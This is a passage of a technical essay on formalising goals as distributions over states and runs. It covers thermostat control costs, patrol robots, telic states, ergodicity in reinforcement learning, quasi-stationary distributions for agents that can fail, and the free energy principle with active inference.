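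$$V=\frac{\sigma^2}{2k}.$$

The usual measure of effort is the mean of $u^2$, which is $k^2V$. Substituting $k=\sigma^2/2V$ gives

$$\mathbb{E}[u^2]=\frac{\sigma^4}{4V}.$$

Halving the variance doubles the effort, and the effort grows without limit as $V$ approaches zero, so no controller of this kind can hold the room at exactly 20 degrees.

No other rule can hold the variance at $V$ with a smaller average squared push. In any steady state, the average change in $x^2$ is zero, so $2\,\mathbb{E}[xu]+\sigma^2=0$. The square of $\mathbb{E}[xu]$ is at most $\mathbb{E}[x^2]\,\mathbb{E}[u^2]$ (the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality), so $\mathbb{E}[u^2]$ is at least $\sigma^4/(4V)$ for any controller. Only a push proportional to the error reaches this bound. A heating system with a maximum push of $m$ therefore cannot get the variance below $\sigma^4/(4m^2)$.

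Suppose $\sigma=1$, with temperature in degrees and time in hours. A controller with $k=0.5$ keeps the variance at 1, so the room is between 19 and 21 degrees about 68% of the time, with a mean squared push of 0.25. Keeping the room in that band 95% of the time requires reducing the variance to about 0.26, which raises the mean squared push to about 0.96. The additional effort increases the share of time the room spends in the target set, which is the same in both cases.

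Systems with several variables bring a further limit, because the control may not act on all of them directly. Chen, Georgiou and Pavon (2014), in *Optimal steering of a linear stochastic system to a final probability distribution*, study systems of the form

$$dx=Ax\,dt+Bu\,dt+B_1\,dw,$$

where $x$ is now a list of variables, the matrix $A$ describes how the system moves by itself, $B$ how the control enters and $B_1$ how the noise enters. They consider Gaussian distributions, which are fixed by a mean and a covariance matrix $\Sigma$ (the variances and the correlations between variables), and they set the mean to zero.

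Steering the system to a Gaussian distribution at one chosen moment is always possible as long as the control can influence every variable at least indirectly. Chen and colleagues prove this for any target covariance and any direction of the noise. Keeping the distribution afterwards, with a constant feedback rule $u=-Kx$, is harder. The covariance has to satisfy

$$A\Sigma+\Sigma A^{\top}+B_1B_1^{\top}+BX^{\top}+XB^{\top}=0$$

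for some matrix $X$. The terms with $X$ are the part that the controller can choose. In directions that the control cannot push directly, these terms vanish, and the system's own motion has to balance the noise there without help. This equation plays the role that the flow constraint plays in an MDP.

The condition is sufficient if the noise acts in every direction in which the control acts. Otherwise, a designer also has to check that the resulting feedback is stable. If it is not, the system can still keep a covariance arbitrarily close to the target.

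A cart on a track shows what the equation excludes. Its position $x$ changes at the rate of its velocity $v$, and the control and the noise are both forces, so they act only on the velocity: $dx=v\,dt$ and $dv=u\,dt+\sigma\,dW$. The mean of $x^2$ changes at the rate $2\,\mathbb{E}[xv]$. In a steady state this rate is zero, so position and velocity must be uncorrelated. A designer may want carts on the right of the track to move left on average and carts on the left to move right, so that the group always closes in on the centre. A controller can produce that distribution for a moment but cannot maintain it, because the spread of the group would keep shrinking. Similarly, a single cart can pass through the centre at any speed but can stay there only at zero speed.

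The zero correlation depends on how the noise enters. In Chen and colleagues' example, random displacements act directly on the position, so $dx=v\,dt+dw$ and $dv=u\,dt$. The noise adds 1 per unit of time to the mean of $x^2$, so a steady state requires $2\,\mathbb{E}[xv]+1=0$, or a covariance of $-\frac12$ between position and velocity. The particles must therefore move toward the centre on average to offset the noise. Their target distribution has a position variance of 1 and a velocity variance of $\frac12$, and the feedback $u=-x-v$ maintains it with a mean squared control of $\frac12$.

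For the cart with noise only in its velocity, the designer can choose both variances freely, at a price. To keep a position variance $V_x$ and a velocity variance $V_v$, the controller needs a mean squared force of

$$\frac{V_v^2}{V_x}+\frac{\sigma^4}{4V_v}.$$

If only the position matters, the minimum effort over all choices of $V_v$ is proportional to $V_x^{-1/3}$, so halving the position variance raises the effort by about 26%, compared with 100% for the room. Holding the cart at a single point still takes unlimited effort.

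### What the shares leave out

A distribution over states specifies how much time the system spends in each state, but not the order in which it visits them. The patrol can split its time into equal thirds in at least three quite different ways. The table gives the share of time in A, the frequency of each move out of A, and the probability that a robot that started in A is there 3,000 steps later.

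| Patrol | Time in A | A to B | A to C | A to A | In A at step 3,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clockwise | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Anticlockwise | 1/3 | 0 | 1/3 | 0 | 1 |
| Random | 1/3 | 1/9 | 1/9 | 1/9 | 1/3 |

The shares of time are identical, and the transition frequencies tell the three patrols apart. Since the robot's action is its choice of the next room, the occupancy of state-action pairs contains these frequencies, but the shares of time in the rooms do not. The probabilities at step 3,000 separate the random patrol from the two rounds, whose distributions at any one moment never converge. (If nobody knows where the robot started, the rounds also look like equal thirds at every step. That describes the observer's ignorance, and one glance at the robot removes it.)

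Which patrol is best depends on the purpose. The clockwise patrol is better for checking for leaks because it never leaves a room empty for more than two steps in a row, while the random patrol misses A for the next ten steps with probability $(2/3)^{10}$, about 1.7%. But a burglar who sees the clockwise robot once can predict its position at every later step, and would learn nothing useful from watching the random one.

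Adding transition frequencies to the goal still does not require the patrol to be unpredictable, because a predictable robot can match those of the random patrol. A robot that repeats the nine-step sequence A, A, B, A, C, B, B, C, C makes each of the nine possible moves, including staying put, exactly once per cycle, so every move has a frequency of 1/9. The burglar can still learn this slightly longer timetable. Specifying the frequencies of all three-room sequences would exclude this robot, but a 27-step cycle matches those too, and such cycles, called de Bruijn sequences, exist for room sequences of every length. To require unpredictability, we need a distribution over whole courses of events.

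### Preferences over distributions of experience

*Goals and the Structure of Experience* (Amir, Tiomkin and Langdon, 2025) defines a goal as a preference relation over probability distributions of experiences. An experience is a finite sequence of observations and actions, such as a rat's turns in a maze and what it observes after each one. For any two distributions, the relation specifies whether the agent prefers one or considers them equally good. In a fixed environment, each policy produces one distribution of experiences, so a goal also ranks policies.

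Every such ranking sorts the distributions into classes whose members are all equally good. Amir and colleagues call these classes telic states, from the Greek *telos*, meaning purpose. In their example, someone can walk to the park by six routes. If only reaching the park matters, the six routes form one telic state. If the person also wants coffee on the way, the routes that pass the café form one telic state and those that don't form another. The idea comes from Dharmakīrti, a Buddhist philosopher of about the seventh century, who argued that we put different things under one concept because they serve the same purpose, as all sorts of vessels are cups to someone who wants to drink.

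Under the goal of equal shares, the clockwise, anticlockwise and random patrols are in the same telic state, and the uncontrolled robot is in another. If the robot must also be unpredictable, the random patrol is in a different telic state from the clockwise and anticlockwise patrols and the nine-step timetable. A telic state here is a set of distributions over runs, whereas a target set contains states of the world. Maximizing an average or total reward is one possible goal among many.

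*Learning telic-controllable state representations*, an earlier paper by Amir, Langdon and Tiomkin (2024), expresses such a preference simply, using a set of desirable experiences. The agent prefers whichever distribution is more likely to produce one of them. Two distributions count as equivalent if these probabilities differ by no more than a threshold $\varepsilon$, since a real agent cannot detect tiny differences. In the paper's example, a random walker wants to be in one region of a line after 30 steps and to avoid another. With $\varepsilon=0.1$, its policies fall into three telic states: those that favour the good region by at least 0.1, those that favour the bad one by at least 0.1, and those in between.

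This rule can distinguish patrols that a condition on average shares cannot. Suppose the desirable experiences are the 300-step runs in which every room gets between 30% and 37% of the steps. The clockwise robot always produces such a run, and the random robot usually does. A robot that picks a room at random at the start and stays there never does, although averaged over many runs it spends a third of its time in each room. But the rule is still linear, since it maximizes the expected value of a score on whole runs. It can rank the clockwise patrol above the random one, but it can't make randomness itself the aim, for the same reason that a reward on actions could not.

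The definition of a goal also allows nonlinear preferences, and Amir and colleagues propose a way to learn under them. The telic distance from a policy to a telic state is the smallest KL divergence between any distribution in that state and the distribution the policy produces. If this distance is $R$ bits, the probability that $N$ runs of the current policy look like a sample from the telic state is roughly $2^{-NR}$. The agent finds the nearest distribution in the desired telic state and adjusts its policy towards that distribution.

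So far there is little evidence that real learners work this way. Amir and colleagues apply the account to a choice between two levers and derive a policy that resembles probability matching, the human tendency to choose an option about as often as it wins. Suppose the left lever wins 70% of the time and the right one 30%, the goal is to win every time, and the agent starts by choosing evenly. After its first full update, the agent chooses left 70% of the time. But the nearest distribution depends on the current policy. If the agent recomputes it after each update, the share of left choices rises to 84%, then 93%, and approaches 100%, which is ordinary maximization. Amir and colleagues also predict that the brain's motivational representations of two experiences differ only if the agent prefers one of them, and they describe their neural predictions as speculative.

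The experiences in this definition are also finite, so it does not directly cover goals about limits. No finite stretch of behaviour can fulfil or spoil such a goal, so it has to be restated over a fixed length, such as shifts of 300 steps, before an agent can rank distributions by it. The restated goal is probably better for the occupants of a heated room, because a finite cold spell does not affect a long-run average.

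More seriously, almost any pattern can count as a goal under this definition. An observer can write a ranking that puts the uncontrolled robot's shares, 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, above all others, and the robot will satisfy it perfectly even though nobody designed it to. Amir and colleagues start from agents whose preferences are given, so the definition describes what such an agent wants but can't show that the robot wants anything.

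## One agent's lifetime and agents that can fail for good

A distribution over runs describes what would happen to many copies of an agent, but each agent gets only one run. The ensemble average is the mean of a quantity over many copies at the same moment, while the time average is its mean along a single life. In *Ergodicity in reinforcement learning*, Baumann, Noorani and colleagues (2026) apply the earlier idea of ergodicity to rewards, calling a reward process ergodic if the two averages agree. Standard reinforcement learning maximizes an expected total, so it optimizes the ensemble average. When the two averages differ, the policy with the best ensemble average can be bad for nearly every agent that follows it.

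### A gamble that grows on average

Baumann and colleagues' main example is a coin game. A player starts with 100 and stakes a fraction $\alpha$ of their wealth on each toss of a fair coin. Heads pays 50% of the stake, and tails loses 40% of it. If the player stakes everything ($\alpha = 1$), each toss multiplies their wealth by 1.5 or 0.6, so their expected wealth rises by 5% a round. After two rounds, the four equally likely results are 225, 90, 90 and 36. Their mean is 110.25, but three of the four are losses.

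A long run contains about as many heads as tails, and one of each multiplies wealth by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9. The typical factor per round is therefore $\sqrt{0.9}\approx0.949$, a loss of about 5%. After 100 rounds the expected wealth is about 13,150, but a player with 50 heads and 50 tails has about 0.52 left. Only 14% of players are ahead after 100 rounds, and about one in 7,000 is ahead after 1,000. The mean keeps rising because a few players have very large fortunes.

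Smaller stakes do better over a lifetime. At stake $\alpha$, each round typically multiplies wealth by $\sqrt{(1+0.5\alpha)(1-0.4\alpha)}$, so wealth typically grows only if $\alpha$ is less than one half. Growth is fastest at a stake of one quarter, typically 0.6% a round. Baumann and colleagues report that the standard algorithm PPO, trained on this game, learned policies that still lost money.

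Expected value can be the right guide when players share their money, which a lone player cannot do. If 10,000 players pool their money after every round and split it equally, each player's wealth grows by close to 5% a round, and betting the full stake is the right choice for all of them.

Averaging the reward over time does not solve the problem either. Baumann and colleagues point out that average-reward reinforcement learning still takes an expectation before dividing by the number of steps, so it also favours the full stake. This does no harm in many problems. The same paper proves that the ensemble average at late steps equals the time average if the Markov chain has finitely many states, a single set of recurring states and no fixed cycle. The theorem does not cover the coin game because wealth, like the drifting angle in the Swimmer task, has no long-run distribution.

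### Three remedies

The first remedy is to maximize the expected change in the logarithm of wealth rather than in wealth itself, which gives a stake of one quarter. At a fixed stake, the logarithm rises or falls by one of the same two amounts whether the player is rich or poor, so its average change is the same over many players as over one long life. If the agent doesn't know the rules of the game, it can learn a transformation from a recorded run by estimating how the size of the rewards depends on the total so far and then removing that dependence. PPO won the coin game when researchers trained it on the transformed rewards. The learned transformation depends only on the total, but in a more complex task it might have to vary with the state and the action.

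In another approach, the agent maximizes a weighted mix of the usual expected reward and the growth rate along its own run, which it estimates with a geometric mean over a sliding window of recent steps. An agent trained this way also won the coin game, with all the weight on growth. So far the method works only for tasks with discrete actions, and someone has to tune the weight and the window length.

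Another method keeps the reward the same but changes the training, so that the agent faces the same gamble many times in one episode and its wealth carries over. Suppose a safe action leaves wealth unchanged, and a risky one multiplies it by 0.6 with probability $p$ and by 1.5 otherwise. The risky action has the higher expected value if $p$ is below 56%, but the higher growth rate only if $p$ is below 44%. As $p$ rises, agents that learn from single rounds switch to the safe action near 56%, and agents that learn from whole sequences switch near 44%. The number of rounds doesn't change which action gives the higher expected wealth, so this method seems to work because the rare, very large gains that raise the expected value hardly ever occur in training.

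Researchers have tried all three methods only on fairly simple problems, such as balancing a pole on a cart. Baumann and colleagues add that nobody has a principled measure of how far a task is from being ergodic.

### The delivery robot

Baumann and colleagues also describe a robot that earns 100 points for each delivery and loses one point per time step. The direct route takes 10 steps but passes through a crowd, where someone wrecks the robot for good on an average of one trip in a hundred. The safe route takes 20 steps.

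Counting points per trip gives 0.99 × 90 = 89.1 for the direct route and 80 for the safe one. The direct route's relative advantage is larger per step, 8.91 against 4. But both averages include only robots that are still working when a trip begins. A robot that always takes the direct route lasts 100 trips on average and is eventually destroyed with probability one, so its long-run average reward per step is 0, compared with 4 for the safe robot.

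An agent that maximizes this long-run average takes the safe route, so this example, unlike the coin game, needs no new method. The direct route is non-ergodic under the paper's strict definition, which requires the ensemble average to equal the time average at every step. But the direct route is ergodic under the paper's weaker definition, which compares the averages only at late steps, because both averages tend to 0.

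Which route earns more on average depends on how long the robot has to work. The direct route earns 8,910 points on average over the robot's whole life. Its expected total is higher than the safe route's for about the first 1,900 steps and lower after that. A company that plans to retire its robots after 1,000 steps would collect more points on average by sending them through the crowd.

### Equal shares in one life

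A patrol robot that picks one of the three rooms at random on the first day and stays there splits its time equally among the rooms only on average over many copies. Under the convex game's penalty, $f(d)=\frac12\sum_s(d(s)-\frac13)^2$, the state distribution averaged over copies has a penalty of 0, but each copy's own distribution has a penalty of 1/3.

Mutti, De Santi and colleagues (2022), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in Convex Reinforcement Learning*, show that this gap affects much of the field. Let $\hat d$ be the shares of time in one run. The usual theory minimizes the left side of the following inequality, and someone who runs the agent once cares about the right side:

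$$f\big(\mathbb{E}[\hat d]\big)\;\le\;\mathbb{E}\big[f(\hat d)\big].$$

The two sides are always equal if $f$ is linear, as it is for ordinary rewards, but they can differ in imitation, exploration and risk-averse learning. In one experiment, an agent had six steps to divide evenly among three states. The best policy for a single run always did so, but the policy that was best over infinitely many runs chose at random in all three states and sometimes divided the steps unevenly.

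The best policy for a single run may need memory. Mutti, De Santi and Restelli (2022), in *The Importance of Non-Markovianity in Maximum State Entropy Exploration*, describe an agent that starts between two rooms and has just enough steps to explore both. An agent without memory has to choose a room at random whenever it is in the middle, so half the time it explores the same room twice. An agent that remembers where it has been goes to the room it has missed. Over infinitely many runs, policies without memory can match any distribution that policies with memory produce, which is why earlier work ignored memory. For a single run, policies without memory are worse in general, and finding the best policy with memory is NP-hard.

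An agent doesn't always need memory to divide its time evenly. The clockwise patrol looks only at the current room, yet it spends equal time in each room over any multiple of three steps. The random patrol spends two steps in each room in just 12% of six-step shifts. But a single-run objective can't favour the random patrol for its unpredictability, and neither can any other objective that averages a score over whole runs.

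Mutti and colleagues suggested in work on convex reinforcement learning that the gap disappears in endless runs. Santos, Sardinha and Melo (2024), in *The Number of Trials Matters in Infinite-Horizon General-Utility Markov Decision Processes*, prove that this is only partly true. For long-run averages, one life and many copies agree if every policy has a single set of recurring states and the penalty is continuous and bounded. With several such sets, each life ends up in one of them, and the gap can remain forever. The gap shrinks in inverse proportion to the number of lives averaged. For $K$ robots that each pick a room and stay, the expected penalty of their combined shares is $1/(3K)$, which is $1/3$ for one robot and $1/300$ for 100.

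If the objective discounts later steps, the gap exists even with a single recurring set, because a limited number of early steps carry most of the weight. Long but finite shifts have a similar problem. The robot that leaves its room with probability 1/1,000 at each step divides its time equally between rooms in the long run, and the theorem applies to it. On a 300-step shift, it still has a 74% chance of never leaving the room it started in.

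One way to plan for a single run is for the agent to keep a record of its past visits and treat that record as part of the state. *Solving General-Utility Markov Decision Processes in the Single-Trial Regime with Online Planning* (2025) presents the first method for endless single runs, which does this and then searches through simulated continuations for the best next action.

Even the average score over single runs may not be what a designer wants, because some runs could be disastrous. Santos, Vital and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Aware General-Utility Markov Decision Processes*, describe a robot that has to explore three rooms evenly, where the passage to the third room may damage it beyond repair. They score a policy by

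$$\frac1\beta\ln\mathbb{E}\big[e^{\beta f(\hat d)}\big],$$

which is close to the average penalty when $\beta$ is small and gives more weight to the worst runs as $\beta$ grows. For example, suppose one policy has a penalty of 0 on 90% of runs and 1 on the rest, and another always has a penalty of 0.3. The first has the lower average, 0.1. At $\beta=5$ its score is 0.55, so the second is better. Likewise, their robot should try the passage if $\beta$ is small, and otherwise keep alternating between the two safe rooms.

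Risk is harder to define for an agent with no final step. Rojas and Lee (2025), in *Ergodic Risk Measures*, argue that measuring risk at one fixed time doesn't suit such an agent because it ignores everything that happens afterwards, and that moving that time to infinity would require unlimited memory. They propose measures designed for endless operation. They assume that new observations must keep affecting the agent's assessments forever, which is reasonable for an agent in a changing world but less obviously so for one on patrol.

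### When failure is certain

Santos, Vital and colleagues discount later steps. If the robot kept using the passage, it would eventually be damaged, however small the risk, and a plain long-run average would reflect only the time after the damage.

In a finite Markov chain, an agent is certain to fail eventually if it can reach a permanently failed state from every other state, as *Quasi-Stationary Distributions for the Voter Model on Complete Bipartite Graphs* (2020) notes. The only invariant measure then puts all its weight on failed states. A thermostat that works for thirty years and then breaks for good has the same long-run average as one that never works. So if we take the definition literally, no system that eventually breaks for good can have a goal such as keeping a room warm.

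Flint raised a similar problem for target sets in *The ground of optimization*. In a sealed chamber, the power source runs out, then the materials degrade until only a uniform gas remains, so strictly speaking there are no optimizing systems. He did not think this was very serious, since physicists and computer scientists often study steady states of things that won't last, but he suggested two fixes. One is to analyse the system on the assumption that something outside it supplies power. The other is to set a finite horizon $T$ and require only that the system tend towards its target up to time $T$.

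Another approach, from probability theory, leaves the system unchanged and considers only agents that have not yet failed. A quasi-stationary distribution is a distribution $\nu$ over the working states such that, if an agent's state has distribution $\nu$ now, it still has distribution $\nu$ at every later step, given that the agent has not failed by then. *Representation and Characterization of Quasistationary Distributions for Markov Chains* (2024) traces the idea to Sewall Wright's 1931 work on gene frequencies and credits Bartlett with the name.

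For example, suppose an agent is in state Good or Bad. From Good it stays with probability 0.9 and goes to Bad with probability 0.1. From Bad it returns to Good with probability 0.5, stays with probability 0.4 and dies with probability 0.1. If a share $g$ of the living agents are in Good and $b$ in Bad, then after one step the shares are $0.9g+0.5b$ and $0.1g+0.4b$, and a share $0.1b$ has died. For the proportions among the survivors to stay the same, both shares must shrink by the same factor $\gamma$:

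$$0.9g+0.5b=\gamma g,\qquad 0.1g+0.4b=\gamma b.$$

These equations have a solution only if $\gamma^2-1.3\gamma+0.31=0$, so $\gamma$ is 0.9854 or 0.3146. The smaller value would make one of the shares negative. The larger gives $g=85.4\%$ and $b=14.6\%$, and 1.46% of the living agents die at each step.

The answer is unique here because the agent can get from each working state to the other. Darroch and Seneta proved this for finite chains, as *Existence and uniqueness of a quasi-stationary distribution for Markov processes* (2012) recounts. With infinitely many states, there may be no quasi-stationary distribution, or more than one. Requiring that the agent can get from any working state to any other excludes agents that wear out irreversibly, since a worn agent can't return to its earlier states.

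Once an agent is in its quasi-stationary regime, its remaining lifetime always has the same distribution, with a mean of about 68.5 steps in the example. *Entropy of absorbed Markov chains* (2019) proves that the last state before death is also independent of the time of death. Because the agent does not age, this may be a fair model of a robot that only accidents destroy, but it is a poor model of an animal.

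### Several regimes for one mortal agent

The quasi-stationary distribution describes the states of the agents still alive at a given step, so it is an ensemble average, not a time average. Other ways of excluding failure give different numbers for the same agent.

| How failure is left out | Share of time in Good |
|---|---|
| An agent that would have died stays in Bad instead | 83.3% |
| Count only agents alive at the moment of the snapshot | 85.4% |
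| Replace each dead agent with a new one in Good | 85.7% |
| Look back over the lives of agents that have survived very long | 87.3% |

The first row corresponds to Flint's outside power source, assuming that agents in Bad die of an empty battery. In the third row, an agent that starts in Good spends on average 60 steps in Good and 10 in Bad over its lifetime. The last figure is the highest because the agents that survive longest are mostly those that happened to spend less time in Bad.

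A single run can also produce the quasi-stationary shares if the agent restarts in the right way after it dies. In *A stochastic approximation approach to quasi-stationary distributions on finite spaces* (2014), a process that dies restarts in a state drawn at random from its own past, with each state's probability equal to the share of past time spent there. Its time averages then converge to the quasi-stationary distribution. The simulated bodies that returned to a starting position after a fall had a regime of the third kind, which depends on the starting position the designer chose.

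The four numbers are close together because death is rare. The regime is well defined under any of the conventions if the system reaches it much faster than it leaves it. In the example, the survivors' distance from the quasi-stationary shares falls by about two thirds at each step. If all agents start in Good, the shares among survivors are within 0.1 percentage points of their final values after five steps, while it takes 49 steps for half of the agents to die. Flint's horizon $T$ should lie between these two times. Over one step, the average describes the starting state, and over 7,000 steps, the average agent is dead 99% of the time.

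Suppose an agent in either state stays with probability 0.94, switches with probability 0.01 and dies with probability 0.05. By symmetry, the quasi-stationary shares are one half each. But agents live 20 steps on average, and among those that started in Good and are still alive after 20 steps, 83% are in Good. The quasi-stationary distribution exists and is unique, but equal shares are not the regime of this system, because most agents die long before their starting state stops mattering and the distribution describes almost none of them.

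Fast settling makes statistics over many copies reliable, but one agent's time average is reliable only if the agent also lives long enough. In the first example, an agent that starts in Good spends 10 steps in Bad on average, with a standard deviation of about 9.5. The fraction of its life that an agent spends in Good is therefore often far from 85%, even though the regime is well defined for the group.

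### What survivors' statistics reward

Looking only at survivors creates a problem when the regime is used as a goal. Suppose the agent in Bad can take an action that returns it to Good with probability 0.5 and otherwise kills it. If it always takes this action, 90.5% of surviving agents are in Good, up from 85.4%. But the death rate rises from 1.46% to 4.75% a step, and the expected lifetime falls from about 68 steps to 21. An agent whose goal is to maximize its probability of being in Good, given that it is alive, should still take the action, because dying in Bad removes a bad state from the record and the goal includes no penalty for death.

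The delivery robot's average of 89 points per trip has the same flaw, because it covers only robots that nobody in the crowd has yet put out of service for good. The goal for an agent that can fail for good must therefore include a value for survival as well as for the statistics of the survivors. These two can conflict, and the quasi-stationary distribution does not determine how much of one to give up for the other.

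## Treating a steady state as preferences: the free energy principle

An agent that can fail permanently needs a goal that covers its survival as well as the long-run statistics of its states. The free energy principle, which the neuroscientist Karl Friston has developed since the 2000s, derives both from a single distribution over those states. A living fish spends nearly all its time in water, within a narrow range of temperatures and with a certain amount of oxygen in its blood. Being on dry land is improbable for a fish, and one that stays there soon dies. Friston proposes treating the states that a lasting thing keeps returning to as the ones it prefers, and the improbable states as the ones it avoids. The goal then needs no separate value for survival, because fatal states are among the improbable ones.

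### From persistence to preference

In *The free energy principle made simpler but not too simple*, Friston, Da Costa and colleagues (2022) assume that a thing exists and ask what follows about its behaviour. This reverses the familiar question in biology of what a thing has to do to go on existing.

Friston and colleagues describe a system by a state $x$ that changes at a rate $f(x)$, plus random noise. The noise makes the state unpredictable, but the probability density over states follows an exact equation. They argue that a thing exists over some period only if this density stays the same throughout. This steady-state density is an invariant measure, as defined in the earlier sections. They also assume that other densities converge to it, so it is an attractor among densities, much like the target distributions of Shen and colleagues.

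The surprisal of a state is $I(x)=-\ln p(x)$, where $p$ is the steady-state density. Friston and colleagues interpret low surprisal as high value, because the states a thing is likely to be in are by definition characteristic of it. Average surprisal equals the entropy of the density, so a thing with low average surprisal keeps to relatively few states. Friston and colleagues connect this to homeostasis, the regulation that holds body temperature or blood sugar within bounds.

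### Climbing and circulating

In an equilibrium steady state, every move is as frequent as its reverse. For example, a film of the random patrol would look the same run backwards. In a non-equilibrium steady state, some moves are more frequent than their reverses, as with a robot that only walks clockwise. Living things are in a non-equilibrium steady state because they need a constant supply of energy to stay as they are, according to *A Mathematical Walkthrough and Discussion of the Free Energy Principle* (2021).

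For any system with a steady-state density, the rate of change splits into two parts:

$$f(x)=-\Gamma\,\nabla I(x)+Q\,\nabla I(x).$$

Here $\Gamma$ is half the variance that the noise adds per unit of time, and $\nabla I$ points in the direction in which surprisal rises fastest. (If $\Gamma$ or $Q$ varies from state to state, the formula needs a correction term.) The $\Gamma$ term moves the system up the gradient of the log density, towards more probable states, which offsets the spreading from the noise.

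The matrix $Q$ is antisymmetric, meaning that it changes sign when its rows and columns swap places. $Q\nabla I$ is therefore at right angles to $\nabla I$, so the second part of the flow moves the system along lines of equal probability. This changes how the system travels through its states without changing the density, just as two patrols can visit the same places in different orders and spend the same share of time at each.

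### A room around 20 degrees

The heated room has the simplest such density. With the earlier push of $-kx$ against noise of strength $\sigma$, the difference $x$ from 20 degrees settles into a Gaussian with variance $V=\sigma^2/2k$, and its surprisal is

$$I(x)=\frac{x^2}{2V}+\text{constant}.$$

Since $\Gamma=\sigma^2/2$, the climbing part is $-\Gamma\,x/V=-kx$, which is the push of the heating. An observer who knew only the density and the noise could therefore recover the controller. The preference the observer infers is a quadratic cost, the kind that control engineers usually choose by hand. With a variance of 1, a reading of 18 degrees has 2.9 bits more surprisal than a reading of 20, and a reading of 16 has 11.5 bits more. If tighter control reduces the variance to 0.26, a reading of 18 has 11.1 bits more surprisal than a reading of 20.

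With only one variable, nothing can circulate, because the only antisymmetric one-by-one matrix is zero. The cart on its track has two variables, position $x$ and velocity $v$, with noise only in the velocity. To keep the variances $V_x$ and $V_v$, the controller applies the force

$$u=-\frac{V_v}{V_x}\,x-\frac{\sigma^2}{2V_v}\,v.$$

The first term pulls the cart back towards the centre and belongs to the circulating part, together with the cart's own motion. The second term slows the cart down and is the climbing part. The earlier formula for the cart's mean squared force has one term for each of these pushes. So the climbing part of the flow does not by itself account for the cart's preference for the centre.

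### Where the free energy comes in

The mathematics so far covers any system with a steady state and does not include perception. Friston and colleagues add perception by dividing the states into four groups. For a thermostat, the thermometer reading is a sensory state, the heater switch is an active state, the electronics are internal states, and the air and the weather are external states. The sensory and active states form a Markov blanket if they statistically separate the internal states from the external ones. Anyone who knows the thermometer reading and the switch position then learns nothing more about the air by inspecting the electronics.

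Internal and external states still vary together, because both vary with the blanket. Friston and colleagues therefore let the most likely internal state, given the sensory state, stand for a probability distribution $q$ over external states. The free energy is

$$F=\text{surprisal of the thing's own states}+D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q\,\|\,\text{actual distribution of external states, given the thing's own}\big).$$

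The divergence cannot be negative, so the free energy is never lower than the surprisal. In the basic theory, Friston and colleagues define $q$ as the actual distribution, so the divergence is zero. Climbing the log density then looks like updating a belief about the world while acting to maximize the evidence for it. Simulations usually need an approximate $q$, and the free energy is then useful because it is easier to compute than the surprisal.

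Friston and colleagues point out that the blanket is symmetric, so one could swap the labels and describe the outside as tracking the inside. By the same mathematics, one could say that the air in the room has beliefs about the thermostat, which is a good reason to read "belief" here as a name for a statistical relation.

### Preferences in planning

Active inference applies these ideas to agents that perceive, plan and act. The central idea, as Kenny (2026) describes it in *Active Inference in Discrete State Spaces from First Principles*, is that a biological agent predicts that its future sensations will come from its steady-state distribution, and acts to fulfil the prediction. A brain that predicts normal body temperature, for example, can make the prediction true through reflexes such as shivering. Kenny adds that to predict what comes next, the agent also needs a model of how one state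 leads to another, because the steady-state distribution treats successive states as independent.

In the usual version for discrete states, a designer gives the agent a preference distribution $P^*$ over states or observations. The agent considers many plans (fixed sequences of actions) and favours those with low expected free energy. This quantity rises with a plan's risk and the ambiguity of the observations the plan would bring, and falls with how much the agent expects to learn, so the agent explores without a separate exploration bonus. The risk at step $t$ is the KL divergence of the predicted distribution $q_t$ from $P^*$.

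Such an agent may not have the patrol's goal, even though its preference is a distribution. Suppose the robot knows exactly where each plan leads, so that $q_t$ gives probability 1 to a single room. The risk is then $-\log_2 P^*$ for that room, and the preference works like an ordinary grade on states. If the preference gives probability 1/3 to each room, every room has the same grade, and the robot has no reason to patrol.

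A policy that picks rooms at random would have zero risk, because its predicted distribution is equal thirds at every step, but it is not one of the fixed plans the agent compares. The preference applies to the distribution the agent predicts for each moment, while the patrol's goal is about the share of time spent in each room over one run.

### Soft, hard and shaped goals

Torresan, Kanai and Baltieri (2025), in *Prior preferences in active inference agents*, tested how the choice of preference distribution affects such agents. Their agents had to cross a three-by-three grid from the top left corner to the bottom right, without knowing in advance what their actions did. Each episode had five steps and allowed four moves, so there were 256 plans, six of which reached the goal.

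A hard goal put nearly all the probability on one square, while a soft goal spread it according to distance from that square. With goal shaping, the agent had a different preference for each step, and together these preferences traced a route. Without shaping, the same preference applied to every step. Torresan and colleagues trained ten agents for each of the four combinations, for 200 episodes.

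| Preference | Result |
|---|---|
| Hard, shaped | All ten agents reached the goal in every episode from the eighth onwards |
| Soft, shaped | Slower to learn, with occasional failures even after the main learning phase |
| Soft, unshaped | Sharp drop at around episode 50, then at least 60% of agents succeeded in most episodes |
| Hard, unshaped | Similar, with a smaller drop but slightly fewer successes overall |

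The unshaped agents were in the goal square 15% of the time with soft goals and 14.2% with hard goals. The maximum possible was 20%, because the goal is four moves away and each episode has only five steps. With ten agents per kind and one tiny maze, this difference means little, but the advantage of shaping is large. However, the shaped agents learned less about the maze. The unshaped agents eventually found all six routes, which might help them if one became blocked, though Torresan and colleagues did not test this.

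The unshaped agents also sometimes rated plans that miss the goal above plans that reach it, because the failing plans had low risk. This can happen when the agent does not know where a plan leads. Suppose the preference gives 0.92 to the goal square and 0.01 to each of the other eight. With a familiar plan that reaches the goal on its fourth move, the agent is certain to be elsewhere on the first three. Each of those steps has a risk of 6.6 bits, for a total of about 20 bits. An untried plan that could leave the agent in any of the nine squares with equal probability has a risk of 2.7 bits a step, or about 11 bits over four moves.

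These agents avoided failing completely because other terms in the calculation counted against unfamiliar plans, and because they chose the action with the most support across all plans instead of following the top-rated one. The problem arises because an unshaped preference is for being at the goal now, so every step of the journey counts against the plan.

Torresan and colleagues conclude that goal-directed behaviour does not follow from minimizing free energy alone. Someone has to specify the preferences, which they regard as effectively the same as designing a reward function. They cite a proof by Lancelot Da Costa and others that, in tasks of fixed length, a version of active inference maximizes reward if the preference distribution is built from the reward.

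### A steady state by assumption

The theory assumes that a given system has a steady state and does not show it. *Some interesting observations on the free energy principle* (2020) describes this assumption as a stipulation. *On Bayesian Mechanics* (2022) gives two reasons for making it: non-equilibrium steady states are an interesting model of biological rhythms, and the assumption simplifies the derivations. Similarly, in the planning theory presented in *A free energy principle for a particular physics* (2019), expected free energy is an upper bound on the surprisal of a future state only if the system converges to its steady state.

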